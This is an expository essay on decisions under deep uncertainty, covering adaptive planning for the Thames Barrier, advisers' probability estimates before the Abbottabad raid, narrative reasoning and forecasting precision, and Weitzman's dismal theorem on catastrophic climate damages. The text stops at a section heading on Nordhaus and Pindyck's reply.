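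London's best-known flood defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich. Pressure to build it followed a catastrophic flood in 1953, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026), but work began only in 1974 and the Queen opened the barrier in 1984. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the river walls upstream of the barrier hold back ordinary high tides, and that the agency closes the gates when it forecasts a tide higher than the walls. Downstream, higher walls have to hold back storm tides as well. The whole system protects about 1.4 million people.

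The sea is rising, but nobody knows how fast it will rise later in the century. In the estuary it has risen by an average of 3.6 mm a year since 1990, against a baseline trend of 1.4 mm (Hatchwell, 2021). The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) puts the rise by 2100 at up to 1.15 metres under a higher climate scenario. A later study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol projected 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by then, according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026). But in the study's "reasonable worst-case scenario", ice sheets become unstable and the rise exceeds 15 metres by 2300.

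Building one set of walls for 2100 would mean choosing one of these figures and risking either walls too low to keep London from flooding or walls so high that they waste money and cut people off from the river.

### Thresholds instead of dates

The planners avoided this bet by working out how high the water could rise before each existing defence became inadequate. That is mostly an engineering question, and the answer doesn't depend on when the water reaches that height. Each measure in the plan therefore has a threshold, set out in *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), and the agency must complete the measure before conditions reach that threshold.

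| Measure | Threshold | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls by 0.3 or 0.6 m | The 0.1% water level at Southend exceeds 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream walls by 0.5 m | The barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Upgrade or replace the barrier | The 0.1% water level at the barrier exceeds 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |

The 0.1% water level is the height that the water has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching in any given year. Heights are in metres above the zero point that British surveyors use. The plan uses probabilities mainly for storm tides, which have long records. Its thresholds do not require a probability for the speed of sea-level rise, which nobody can estimate defensibly.

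Brand and Haigh explain in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that the limit is 50 closures because more would leave too little time for the maintenance that keeps the gates reliable. Higher walls upstream allow the agency to let higher tides through and close the gates less often.

The plan keeps seven options open for the barrier itself, counting variants by location. The agency could upgrade the existing gates, or postpone that upgrade by letting storm tides spill into four storage areas on the marshes. It could also build a new barrier downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. Any of these sites could instead have a second set of gates and locks for ships, so that the barrier could close on many ordinary tides too.

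The Environment Agency finds that the four options without locks have very similar costs and benefits, and says that current projections do not justify the cost of locks. But it expects to need a barrier with locks by 2120 whichever option it chooses, and plans to convert the earlier structure into one, so choosing an option without locks now does not rule out adding them later.

### What the first full review changed

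The Environment Agency monitors the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. It tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the number of people on the floodplain. The agency last fully updated the plan in 2023. A summary of the 15-year monitoring review followed in August 2026, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023).

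The 2023 update brought the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward by 15 years. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) attributes the earlier date to more frequent use of the barrier, although the sea was rising at the rates the planners had anticipated. Brand and Haigh had built a model that counts barrier closures in simulations of many possible combinations of sea level, storm surges, river flows and forecasting errors. It showed that closures would cluster in years when natural tidal cycles peak, so the barrier could reach its limit sooner than the average sea level suggested.

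The number of closures is an awkward indicator because it also depends on rain and on the agency's rules. In the winter of 2013–14 the agency closed the barrier 50 times, which is the plan's limit for an average year. But Carbon Brief (2014) found that of the 43 closures up to 18 February, 38 were for river floods and only five for tides. A trigger based on the raw count from that one winter would have started work on the walls because of heavy rain. The agency now plans to stop using the barrier for smaller river floods, which will leave more closures available for tides.

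The update also brought the decision on the barrier's future forward from 2050 to 2040, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The new or upgraded barrier must still be working by 2070, so the agency has in effect raised its estimate of the lead time from 20 years to 30. It also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream walls from five years to between 10 and 15. The original plan favoured two options for the barrier, but the agency now keeps all options open and will reassess them by 2030.

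In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that officials at the agency expected to need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060, and that building it could take up to 30 years. If both figures are right, the latest safe date for deciding to build it is between 2020 and 2030, and may already have passed. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, adds that the officials put the cost at £20 billion or more, compared with earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion. The officials expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035. If that is an annual average, the barrier would reach its limit 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

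These dates come from unnamed officials. On the record, the agency's director for flood risk said it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier. According to Rosanes, officials also doubted whether the agency could get enough riverside landowners to cooperate in raising the upstream walls. This weakness in the plan has little to do with climate science. Planners can use a threshold to work out when a measure must be ready, but they still depend on other people to build it.

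### Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and colleagues (2013) turned this kind of planning into a general method in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*. Planners first state their objectives, then run the existing policy through many scenarios that unfold year by year to find the conditions under which it stops meeting those objectives, called its *adaptation tipping point*. They then do the same for every measure they might add.

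Planners use the scenarios to convert each tipping point into a range of dates. A wall that copes with 400 mm of sea-level rise lasts 100 years if the sea rises 4 mm a year, but only about 33 years at 12 mm. Planners then work out which other measures would still be available when the wall is no longer sufficient, and draw them on a map like a metro plan, where each line is a measure and each station is a chance to change to another. A cheap wall may turn out to be a dead end on this map if its foundations cannot support a higher one.

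People with different priorities can prefer different routes on the same map. Once planners have chosen a route, they specify which signs to monitor, which values will trigger a switch to another route, and what they must do now to keep later routes open. Compared with RDM, the method used on the Colorado, the pathways method places more emphasis on the order of measures and on which early choices block later ones.

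The Netherlands uses this approach in its national Delta Programme for flood protection and freshwater supply. A Delta Commissioner proposes an updated programme each year, a dedicated fund pays for it, and the government reviews the main decisions every six years. One of these decisions concerned the IJsselmeer, a large lake separated from the sea by a dam. The lake drains into the sea by gravity, which becomes harder as the sea rises. In 2008 a state commission proposed letting the lake rise by as much as 1.5 metres, which would have meant rebuilding the defences around it. The programme chose instead to install pumps and maintain the average winter level until 2050, with the option of a smaller rise later.

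On the sandy parts of their coast, the Dutch add sand every year to replace what the sea removes. If the sea rises faster, they can add more. This measure hardly needs a trigger, because they can expand it so quickly.

### When to start

For measures that take longer, planners need to distinguish the threshold from the trigger. The threshold is the value at which the existing defence stops being sufficient, and the trigger is the value at which work on the next one must begin. If the indicator moves at a steady rate $r$ and the lead time is $L$, the trigger for a threshold $T$ is

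$x^* = T - rL$.

The trigger for starting work should be below the threshold by the amount the indicator will rise during the lead time. If a new wall takes 15 years and the sea rises 4 mm a year, the sea will rise 60 mm during the work, so the trigger is 60 mm below the threshold. If the sea rises 12 mm a year, the trigger is 180 mm below it.

Planners can apply the rule without a probability, but they need the rate of sea-level rise, which is uncertain. Suppose they set the trigger at 60 mm below the threshold and sea-level rise accelerates to 12 mm a year just as work starts. The sea reaches the threshold after five years, and London lacks adequate protection for the next ten. If they set the trigger at 180 mm and the sea keeps rising at 4 mm a year, it takes 45 years to reach the threshold and the wall is ready 30 years early.

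Planners can reduce the cost of the cautious trigger by splitting the lead time into preparation and construction. Suppose preparation (design, permits and buying land) takes ten of the 15 years and construction takes five. Planners start preparation when the sea is 180 mm below the threshold and construction when it is 60 mm below. If the sea rises 12 mm a year, the wall is finished just in time. If it rises 4 mm a year, construction starts 30 years after preparation does, and the wall is ready only ten years early. The preparatory work may go out of date in the meantime, but this usually wastes less money than building an unnecessary wall.

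Infrequent reviews add to the lead time. If planners check the indicator every five years, it may pass the trigger almost five years before they notice. To be safe, they should use 20 years in the formula instead of 15, which moves the triggers to 80 mm and 240 mm below the threshold. The formula also assumes that the indicator changes at a steady rate. Barrier closures may not increase steadily even when the sea rises steadily, so for that threshold the agency needs a model like Brand and Haigh's.

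### What waiting is worth

The case for keeping several routes open rests on a result from 1970s economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area irreversibly. They showed that if people expect to learn more about the benefits, an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage, because it prevents them from using what they learn. Claude Henry (1974) independently found the same effect in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible choices too readily.

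For example, suppose a riverside site could hold either houses or a future flood barrier. Houses built today are worth 20, and houses built in ten years are worth 15 because of the delay. If the sea rises fast, keeping the site for a barrier is worth 35. If it rises slowly, an empty site is worth nothing. Let the chance of a fast rise be 40%.

A planner who expects to learn nothing can get 20 by building now, 15 by building later, or $0.4 \times 35 = 14$ by never building. She builds now. But if she will know in ten years how fast the sea is rising, she can keep the site in the fast future and build houses in the slow one. Waiting is then worth

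$0.4 \times 35 + 0.6 \times 15 = 23$,

which is more than 20, so she waits. Learning has raised the value of waiting from 15 to 23. Economists call the difference of 8 the *quasi-option value*.

The chance of a fast rise need not be exactly 40%. With learning, waiting is better than building now whenever that chance is above 25%. Without learning, keeping the site empty is better than building now only when it is above about 57%. Under minimax regret, which uses no probabilities, waiting is the better choice because it can turn out at most 5 worse than the best option, while building now can turn out 15 worse. Under maximin, building is the better choice because it yields 20 whatever the sea does, so keeping options open is not the same as avoiding the worst case.

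Keeping the barrier options open also costs money, because the Environment Agency needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. The agency is still narrowing down areas of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 square kilometres at Gravesend Reach.

### When waiting loses

The advantage of waiting disappears if planners learn too slowly. Suppose the planner has a probability $q$ of finding out within ten years how fast the sea is rising. Waiting is worth $23q + 15(1-q)$, which exceeds 20 only if $q$ is above 62.5%. Sea level varies from year to year because of weather and tidal cycles, so planners can take a long time to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a few high years. A research project at the University of Southampton has looked for ways to detect accelerations earlier, because an adaptive plan works only if the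 warning leaves enough time to act.

Even if planners learn quickly, evidence can come too late when a defence takes decades to build. If a barrier takes 30 years to build and the sea could reach the threshold in 35, planners can safely wait five years before starting. If they waited for evidence that arrived in year ten, the barrier could be finished five years too late. They would have to decide on the evidence available by year five, or find a quicker way to protect the city in the meantime. On the Thames, one such measure is over-rotating the existing gates, which adjusts their height to hold back slightly higher storm tides.

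Waiting also fails when the harm comes before the warning. The Thames plan works because tide gauges detect sea level rise long before the defences become inadequate. If planners had used the first serious flood as their trigger, they would have learned of the danger only through the damage it caused, as London did in 1953.

Ice sheets may be closer to this case, because a collapse could become unavoidable before it raises the sea much. A rise of 15 metres by 2300 averages about 55 mm a year. At that rate, the trigger for a barrier that takes 30 years to build would be more than 1.6 metres below its threshold. If the existing defences could cope with only one metre of rise, construction would need to have started already. The rise would probably be slower at first, but planners who waited for it to speed up might have too little time to build. They would need an earlier sign from the ice,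 and glaciologists do not agree on which observation would show that a collapse had begun.

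## Narrative reasoning and the decision to raid Abbottabad

In spring 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to attack a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden might be living. Unlike the Thames planners, who can wait for a tide gauge to reach a set level, Obama had no clear signal to act. Analysts had watched the house for months without getting a clear look at the man they suspected was bin Laden, and the longer they watched, the more likely he was to notice and leave.

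The evidence was circumstantial. The CIA had followed a man it believed had once carried messages for bin Laden. In a phone call, the man had hinted that he was working for his old associates again. He lived behind high walls in a house with no telephone or internet connection, and another man regularly walked in the courtyard but never left the property. All of this would also fit a different terrorist leader, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

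In March Obama asked his advisers how sure they were. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Most others were near 80%, but some went as low as 40% or 30%. Michael Leiter, who headed the National Counterterrorism Center, put it at about 40% in one meeting, according to a Bob Woodward report quoted by emptywheel (2011). Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* recounts that Obama summed up by calling it "50-50" and a flip of a coin. He later complained that his advisers had given him "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" instead of useful information.

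At the end of April Obama ordered a helicopter raid, and on 2 May, local time, US Navy SEALs killed bin Laden in the house. The raid's success does not show that Obama decided well, because the same evidence could have led the SEALs to a drug dealer. Some scholars think the advisers at the meeting should have handled their probabilities better, and others think they should not have used probabilities at all.

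### The case for combining the estimates

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser think that Obama's confusion was avoidable. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, begin with an adviser who finds 40% and 80% equally plausible. He is like someone who must draw a marble from one of two urns without knowing which is which, where 40% of the marbles in one urn are red and 80% in the other. His chance of drawing red is

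$0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 80\% = 60\%$.

If he acted on any lower figure, he would be treating the 40% estimate as the more plausible, which contradicts his stated belief. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that a range of probabilities always implies a single number, so analysts may as well state it.

The estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69% if weighted equally, but there are reasons to weight them unequally. The lowest came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount it. The team leader may have become too attached to his own work. Morell had taken part in the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, which had made him wary of incomplete evidence, perhaps rightly. Still, the exact weights make little difference. The average is 78% without the lowest estimate, and 70% without the highest as well. Obama would have had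 to put about three-quarters of the weight on the red team to get down to 50%.

Averaging works only if the advisers have seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts both think a war is 5% likely. One then learns of secret arms imports and raises her estimate to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises his to 40%. If they shared what they knew, both would probably go above 40%, so an average of 35% would be too low. This was less of a problem in the Abbottabad decision. According to Morell, everyone was looking at the same material, and their estimates differed because of past experience.

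Obama also needed to know whether waiting would help, and he could not tell that from estimates ranging from 30% to 95%. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the advisers should have said how much their estimate might change within a month. They give two invented examples in which the current estimate is 70%. In the first, the CIA has tried every source, and in a month the estimate will be 60%, 70% or 80%. In the second, there is a 35% chance of confirming that bin Laden is there, a 15% chance of ruling it out, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. Waiting is worth much more in the second case, for the same reason that it was worth keeping the riverside site empty until the planner knew how fast the sea was rising.

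The weak point in this argument is the step from a range to its midpoint. A person who says that the probability is between 40% and 80% may have no view about which part of the range is more plausible, but the urn example assumes one. By the same rule, someone who knows nothing should act as if the probability were 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this for choices that must be made immediately, and they regard Ellsberg's preference for known odds as a fallacy. Anyone who finds that preference reasonable will not be persuaded by more urn examples. Still, Abbottabad suits their method unusually well, because the question had only two possible answers and the advisers had thought of both.

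Whether the choice of probability affects the decision depends on the stakes. Suppose, using invented values, that finding bin Laden is a gain of 100 and raiding the wrong house is a loss of 60, both compared with doing nothing. The raid then breaks even at a probability of 60/160, or 37.5%, so both Obama's 50% and the average of 69% favour it. If raiding the wrong house is instead a loss of 150, the break-even probability is 60%, and the decision depends on which figure he uses. On this analysis, a president who orders the raid at even odds must think that a success would gain more than a failure would lose.

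### Asking what is going on

John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, use the same meeting in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) as a warning against invented numbers. They think Obama meant that he would have to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was in the house, not that the probability was one half. Both sides can quote Obama's later account. A week after the raid, he told *60 Minutes* that it had been "a 55-45 situation", which sounds like an estimate, but in his next sentence, which WUSF (2014) also gives, he explained that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there.

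Kay thinks it is meaningless to say that Philadelphia has a 70% probability of being the capital of Pennsylvania, because either it is the capital or it isn't. The same would apply to bin Laden's presence in a house. A Bayesian would answer that the number describes the speaker's belief, not the city. Kay replies that sensible people decline to bet on most things, not least because whoever offers the bet probably knows more than they do. That is good advice when people can refuse a bet, but Obama couldn't, because leaving the house alone was also a choice.

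Kay and King recommend starting with the question "what is going on here?" instead of estimating probabilities. The decision-maker looks for the explanation that best fits what she knows. She uses it to form a *reference narrative*, a realistic account of how she expects things to go, such as a business plan or the course of a policy. Kay and King define risk as whatever might derail that narrative. The decision-maker then gets other people to challenge her narrative, and chooses a plan that will still turn out tolerably if the narrative proves wrong.

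Kay and King base their case for challenging the prevailing story partly on the invasion of Iraq. They think the failures there came more from too little challenge to the story about Saddam Hussein than from possibilities nobody had imagined. Those failures led to reforms that required American analysts to express their confidence as probabilities, which is why Obama heard so many percentages. Kay and King think this was the wrong remedy. But the red team challenged the prevailing story in just the way they want, and the president received its conclusion as a probability.

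The last step, choosing a plan that still works if the narrative is wrong, calls for a robust strategy. The decision to raid the Abbottabad compound fits that description fairly well. Obama's military planners had also given him the option of bombing the compound, which would have risked fewer American lives. But bombs would have killed the women and children living there whoever the man was, and might have left no proof of his identity, which a raiding party could establish. Obama also insisted that the force be strong enough to fight its way out if Pakistani troops arrived, so the planners added reserve helicopters. One of the two helicopters carrying the SEALs crashed in the compound, and a reserve aircraft flew some of them out.

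Someone who multiplied probabilities by payoffs could also have recommended spare helicopters, so the raid does not show which method is better. The Colorado analysts used scenario discovery to find the conditions under which a plan would fail. Kay and King offer no equivalent, so a president who follows them must rely on the people in the room to think of those conditions. Kay does borrow two general precautions from engineering that help even against unforeseen failures: building a system in parts, so that one can fail without the rest, and keeping more capacity than seems necessary.

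*Risk, Uncertainty, and the Lies We Tell Ourselves about the Difference*, a review of the book in Law & Liberty, objects that Kay and King chose their examples of bad modelling with hindsight. If nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, Kay and King cannot know that ignoring the models would have worked better. The reviewer also finds them vague about how narratives manage uncertainty, since they want a reference narrative to be secure but criticise bureaucrats who protect theirs too well. He adds that seeking robustness looks like optimising after all. The complaint about robustness is the weakest, because a planner can combine robustness with satisficing. The hindsight objection is harder to answer, and it applies equally to a success like the Abbottabad raid.

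### Conviction Narrative Theory

Kay and King mostly give advice. *Conviction Narrative Theory*, by the psychologists Samuel Johnson, Avri Bilovich and David Tuckett (2023), describes how people actually choose when they cannot list the outcomes or attach probabilities to them. It defines a narrative as a mental representation of what causes what, in what order, what the situation resembles, and which parts of it are good or bad. It divides the use of narratives into four processes.

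- **Explanation.** People adopt the narrative that seems to account best for the evidence. They judge this by rules of thumb, such as preferring simple explanations or ones that cover many observations, and experience the result as a feeling that the story is right.
- **Simulation.** They run the chosen narrative forward to imagine what would follow from an action. They usually imagine one future for each action instead of averaging over several.
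- **Evaluation.** They respond emotionally to the imagined future. Excitement draws them towards the action and anxiety turns them away from it.
- **Communication.** They pass on fragments of the narrative to persuade and coordinate with others. Stories that are easy to remember and useful for decisions spread, and shape what the next person finds plausible.

At Abbottabad, for example, an adviser might adopt the story that the man in the courtyard was bin Laden, picture the SEALs finding him, and feel drawn to the raid. A colleague who remembered Iraq might picture them finding a stranger. Tuckett and Nikolic (2017) stressed in an earlier statement of the theory, *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*, that such narratives let people feel "sufficiently convinced to act". That explains how people can act when there are good arguments on both sides,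 but a false story can also produce conviction.

Some of the evidence comes from interviews with 52 experienced money managers in 2007 and 2011. When they explained why they had bought or sold a security, they consistently told stories. Of 165 accounts of purchases from the first round, 45% featured the manager spotting something attractive through exceptional skill or effort, and only 11% mentioned managers managing their own emotions. As Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, interviews cannot establish how people think while deciding. This is because a manager who had used a spreadsheet might still tell an interviewer a story.

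Their experiments are more direct. In one set, people read about invented companies and predicted what their share prices would be in two weeks. The researchers told some people about good or bad news that had come out before the latest price. Standard finance theory implies that such news should not affect the forecast, because the price already reflects it. People predicted a rise of 4.3% with no news, a rise of 10.1% after good news, and a fall of 5.9% after bad news. They seem to have classed each company as good or bad and expected its story to continue that way. In another experiment, people extrapolated recent price changes even when told that the changes were random.

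Another experiment bears more closely on rare disasters. Investors learned that one government policy was 75% likely and another 25% likely, and then forecast market prices. Their forecasts changed a great deal when the researchers varied the effect of the likelier policy, but not at all when they varied the effect of the less likely one. The investors had rounded 75% up to certainty. If the likelier policy would lower prices by 10% and the other would leave them unchanged, the weighted forecast is a fall of 7.5%. Someone who rounds in this way predicts a fall of 10%, and would predict the same even if the less likely policy meant a crash. Johnson and colleagues note, however, that people do consider several possibilities when one of them involves danger or a moral violation, and that expertise may help.

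The researchers detected narrative thinking by looking for mistakes, so the evidence that people think in narratives is also evidence that narratives mislead them. Johnson and colleagues reply that a habit can look foolish in a laboratory, where the odds are available, and still serve people well outside it, where the odds are unavailable. This is possible but hard to test, because one would need to show that people who reason by narrative do better than others at problems whose odds nobody knows.

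The journal printed 27 peer commentaries on the theory. *Psychological frameworks augment even classical decision theories* (2023) argues that the theory need not conflict with classical decision theory, which assumes very little about psychology. Savage's theorem, for instance, concerns the pattern of a person's choices, not her thoughts. She could reach every decision by telling herself stories and still choose as if she were maximising expected utility. The rounding experiment suggests that people often don't choose this way, but that is a finding about how well they choose, not a defect in Savage's standard. Other commentators asked for a richer formal model of the theory and questioned whether conviction narratives drive individual decisions.

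### When detail makes a story more believable

A story becomes more convincing as it gains detail, and less likely to be true. If $A$ and $B$ are two events, then

$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$,

because every case in which both happen is a case in which $A$ happens. Breaking this rule is the *conjunction fallacy*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their best-known example describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

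In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman also asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress to estimate probabilities for the following year. Some estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and others that of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Adding a cause more than tripled the average estimate, although two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone.

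Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. Larry Gregory and colleagues (1982) found that imagining an outcome can also affect behaviour. They told some householders about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying those benefits. Of those who imagined the benefits, 47% later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who were told about them.

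The effect depends on how easily people can imagine the event. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Doing so made the disease seem likelier when its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle pain, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. This is a concern for anyone who relies on narratives to govern new technology, because an unprecedented catastrophe may be hard to picture for reasons unrelated to its probability.

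Kay and King defend narrative reasoning against the Linda problem by arguing that people who hear about Linda are judging which description makes sense of her, not calculating, and so commit no error of probability. The wording of such questions does affect the answers. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack at all. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did so.

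The answer works less well for the professional forecasters, who knew that they were estimating probabilities. A better defence is that no individual forecaster contradicted himself, since each saw only one version of the question. The mention of Poland may have reminded some of a route to a crisis that their colleagues had overlooked, in which case the 0.14% estimate was too low. Such reminders are a reason to write narratives when looking for ways a plan could fail, but they don't justify treating the most detailed story as the most probable, which scenario planners are also tempted to do.

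### How much accuracy the numbers add

Vague descriptions of probability can also mislead decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses this story to introduce a large test of whether numerical probability estimates in foreign policy are informative or only look precise.

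They used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Their data contain 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They scored each forecast by its squared distance from what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it does not.

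The researchers then rounded the forecasts to imitate vaguer language and scored them again. Rounding to two categories imitates phrases like "we judge that", which mean only that something is likely. Three categories correspond to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to a scale from "remote" to "almost certain". The intelligence agencies' current version of that scale has narrower categories at both ends. The table gives the median increase in error for all forecasters and for "superforecasters", the top 2% each year.

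| Categories after rounding | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 22.1% | 141.7% |
| Three | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Seven, equal in width | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Seven, as agencies now define them | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Rounding therefore lost information, most of it from the best forecasters. Once the researchers allowed for a forecaster's general accuracy, the ability to use fine distinctions did not depend on mathematical skill or education, and an hour's training improved it. As the last row shows, the typical loss is small if everyone agrees on the range that each of seven phrases covers. The evidence is strongest against using only two or three categories.

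Very rare events are a partial exception. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman noted that precision improved accuracy especially for such events. Rounding superforecasters' most extreme forecasts into seven equal categories clearly hurt accuracy, raising the median error by 32%. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding reduced the median error by 0.5%, although it raised the mean. An ordinary forecaster's distinction between 2% and 7% may therefore contain little information.

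The tournaments undermine the claim that numbers are useless for events without a statistical record. They show that people can estimate the chances of such events well enough for the differences between their estimates to matter, whatever one thinks the numbers mean. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) discuss the old objection, which they trace to Keynes among others, that unique events have no probabilities. Some scholars reply that every event is unique in some way, so its probability depends on the class one puts it in. Knight had the same difficulty with the factory owner.

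Kay and King can fairly reply that the organisers had already removed most of the radical uncertainty. Each question had two possible answers, and a judge could say by a set date which was correct. The forecasters never had to decide what to ask, which is where Kay and King want people to start. The tournament also did not compare narrative with numerical reasoning, since participants could reason however they liked. Superforecasters typically drew on many kinds of information instead of one theoretical framework, and some may well have reached their percentages by weighing several stories.

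Friedman and colleagues give further reasons for caution. They rounded the numbers themselves rather than asking a separate group to forecast in words. They also tested only predictions, not judgments about the present, such as whether a terrorist is hiding in a particular house. They expect the present to be easier to judge, but had no data to check this.

The most serious limit of this evidence for long-term policy is its short time horizon. The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed. Precision helped at both the shorter and the longer horizons in the data, but none of the questions ran for decades. Forecasts of the price of copper twenty years ahead, one of Keynes's examples, or of an AI catastrophe later this century have no comparable record of hits and misses, so nobody has shown that rounding them to the nearest ten per cent would make them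 less accurate.

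## Climate policy under extreme and unknown damages

Climate scientists can put a defensible probability distribution on how much a given amount of greenhouse gas will warm the planet, but not on how much people will emit or how much damage extreme warming would do.

The usual measure of the second step is *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, currently gives a best estimate of 3°C, with about a two-in-three chance that the true value lies between 2.5°C and 4°C (Cai 2025, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*). The IPCC's 2007 range was 2°C to 4.5°C, and evidence has since narrowed it.

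Damages are much harder to estimate. In DICE, the best-known economic model of climate change, losses rise smoothly with temperature and reach 19% of output at 10°C of warming. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a steeper curve, on which 6°C destroys half of output. Nobody has the data to decide between the two curves, because few studies estimate impacts beyond about 2.5°C. Tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, add to the uncertainty. In one study that Cai co-wrote, allowing for five interacting tipping points raised the *social cost of carbon*, the damage done by emitting one more tonne, almost eightfold.

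### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that not knowing the spread of possible outcomes can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. He reached this conclusion using the standard rule of maximising expected utility.

Economists often assume that the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to $C^{-\eta}$, where $C$ is consumption relative to today's and $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. With $\eta = 2$, an extra unit is worth four times as much as it is today if consumption halves, and 100 times as much if consumption falls to a tenth. A policy that protects future consumption is therefore most valuable in the worst futures.

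Let $y = \ln C$, so that a large negative $y$ is a disaster, and let $f(y)$ be its probability density. The expected value of one more unit of future consumption is then proportional to

$\int e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$.

If $y$ follows a bell curve whose mean and standard deviation are known, this integral is finite. The value of the extra unit grows quickly as $y$ falls, but the probability of such low values shrinks even faster.

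In practice the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations and allow for the chance that it is larger than her estimate. Her prediction for $y$ is therefore an average of many bell curves, some narrow and some wide, and far from the centre the wide ones account for nearly all the probability. Under standard assumptions, this average is a Student-t distribution. Its tail shrinks only as a power of the distance, roughly $|y|^{-(n+k)}$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ is the strength of prior knowledge. Statisticians call a tail *fat* if it shrinks more slowly than an exponential, as this one does.

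The integrand in the bad tail is now roughly $e^{\eta|y|}\,|y|^{-(n+k)}$. The exponential eventually outgrows the power term however large $n$ is, so the integral diverges. If $\eta = 2$ and $n + k = 30$, for example, the integrand is about $5 \times 10^{-22}$ at $y = -10$ but about $7 \times 10^{26}$ at $y = -100$. Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk slightly.

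At $y = -100$, however, consumption would be less than $10^{-43}$ of today's, and everyone would have starved long before it fell that far. Weitzman therefore set a floor under consumption, below which people die, and derived it from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If $\lambda$ is the value of a life in multiples of yearly consumption, with $\eta = 2$ the floor is $1/(1+\lambda)$ of today's consumption. Studies of individuals suggest a $\lambda$ of roughly 100, which puts the floor at about 1%. A $\lambda$ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1%.

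Nobody knows what $\lambda$ should be for the loss of a whole civilisation. The *dismal theorem* states that as $\lambda$ increases without limit, so does the expected value of protecting future consumption, whatever finite amount of evidence the analyst has. In practice, the answer therefore depends on a number she cannot estimate. When the spread of outcomes is unknown, ordinary expected utility produces an aversion similar to the dislike of unknown odds that Ellsberg described, so Weitzman did not have to assume that dislike separately.

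To show that the tail might matter for the climate, Weitzman averaged the upper ends of 22 studies of climate sensitivity and added an allowance for gases released by thawing soils. He estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and thought their crudeness made the tail harder to ignore.

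### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

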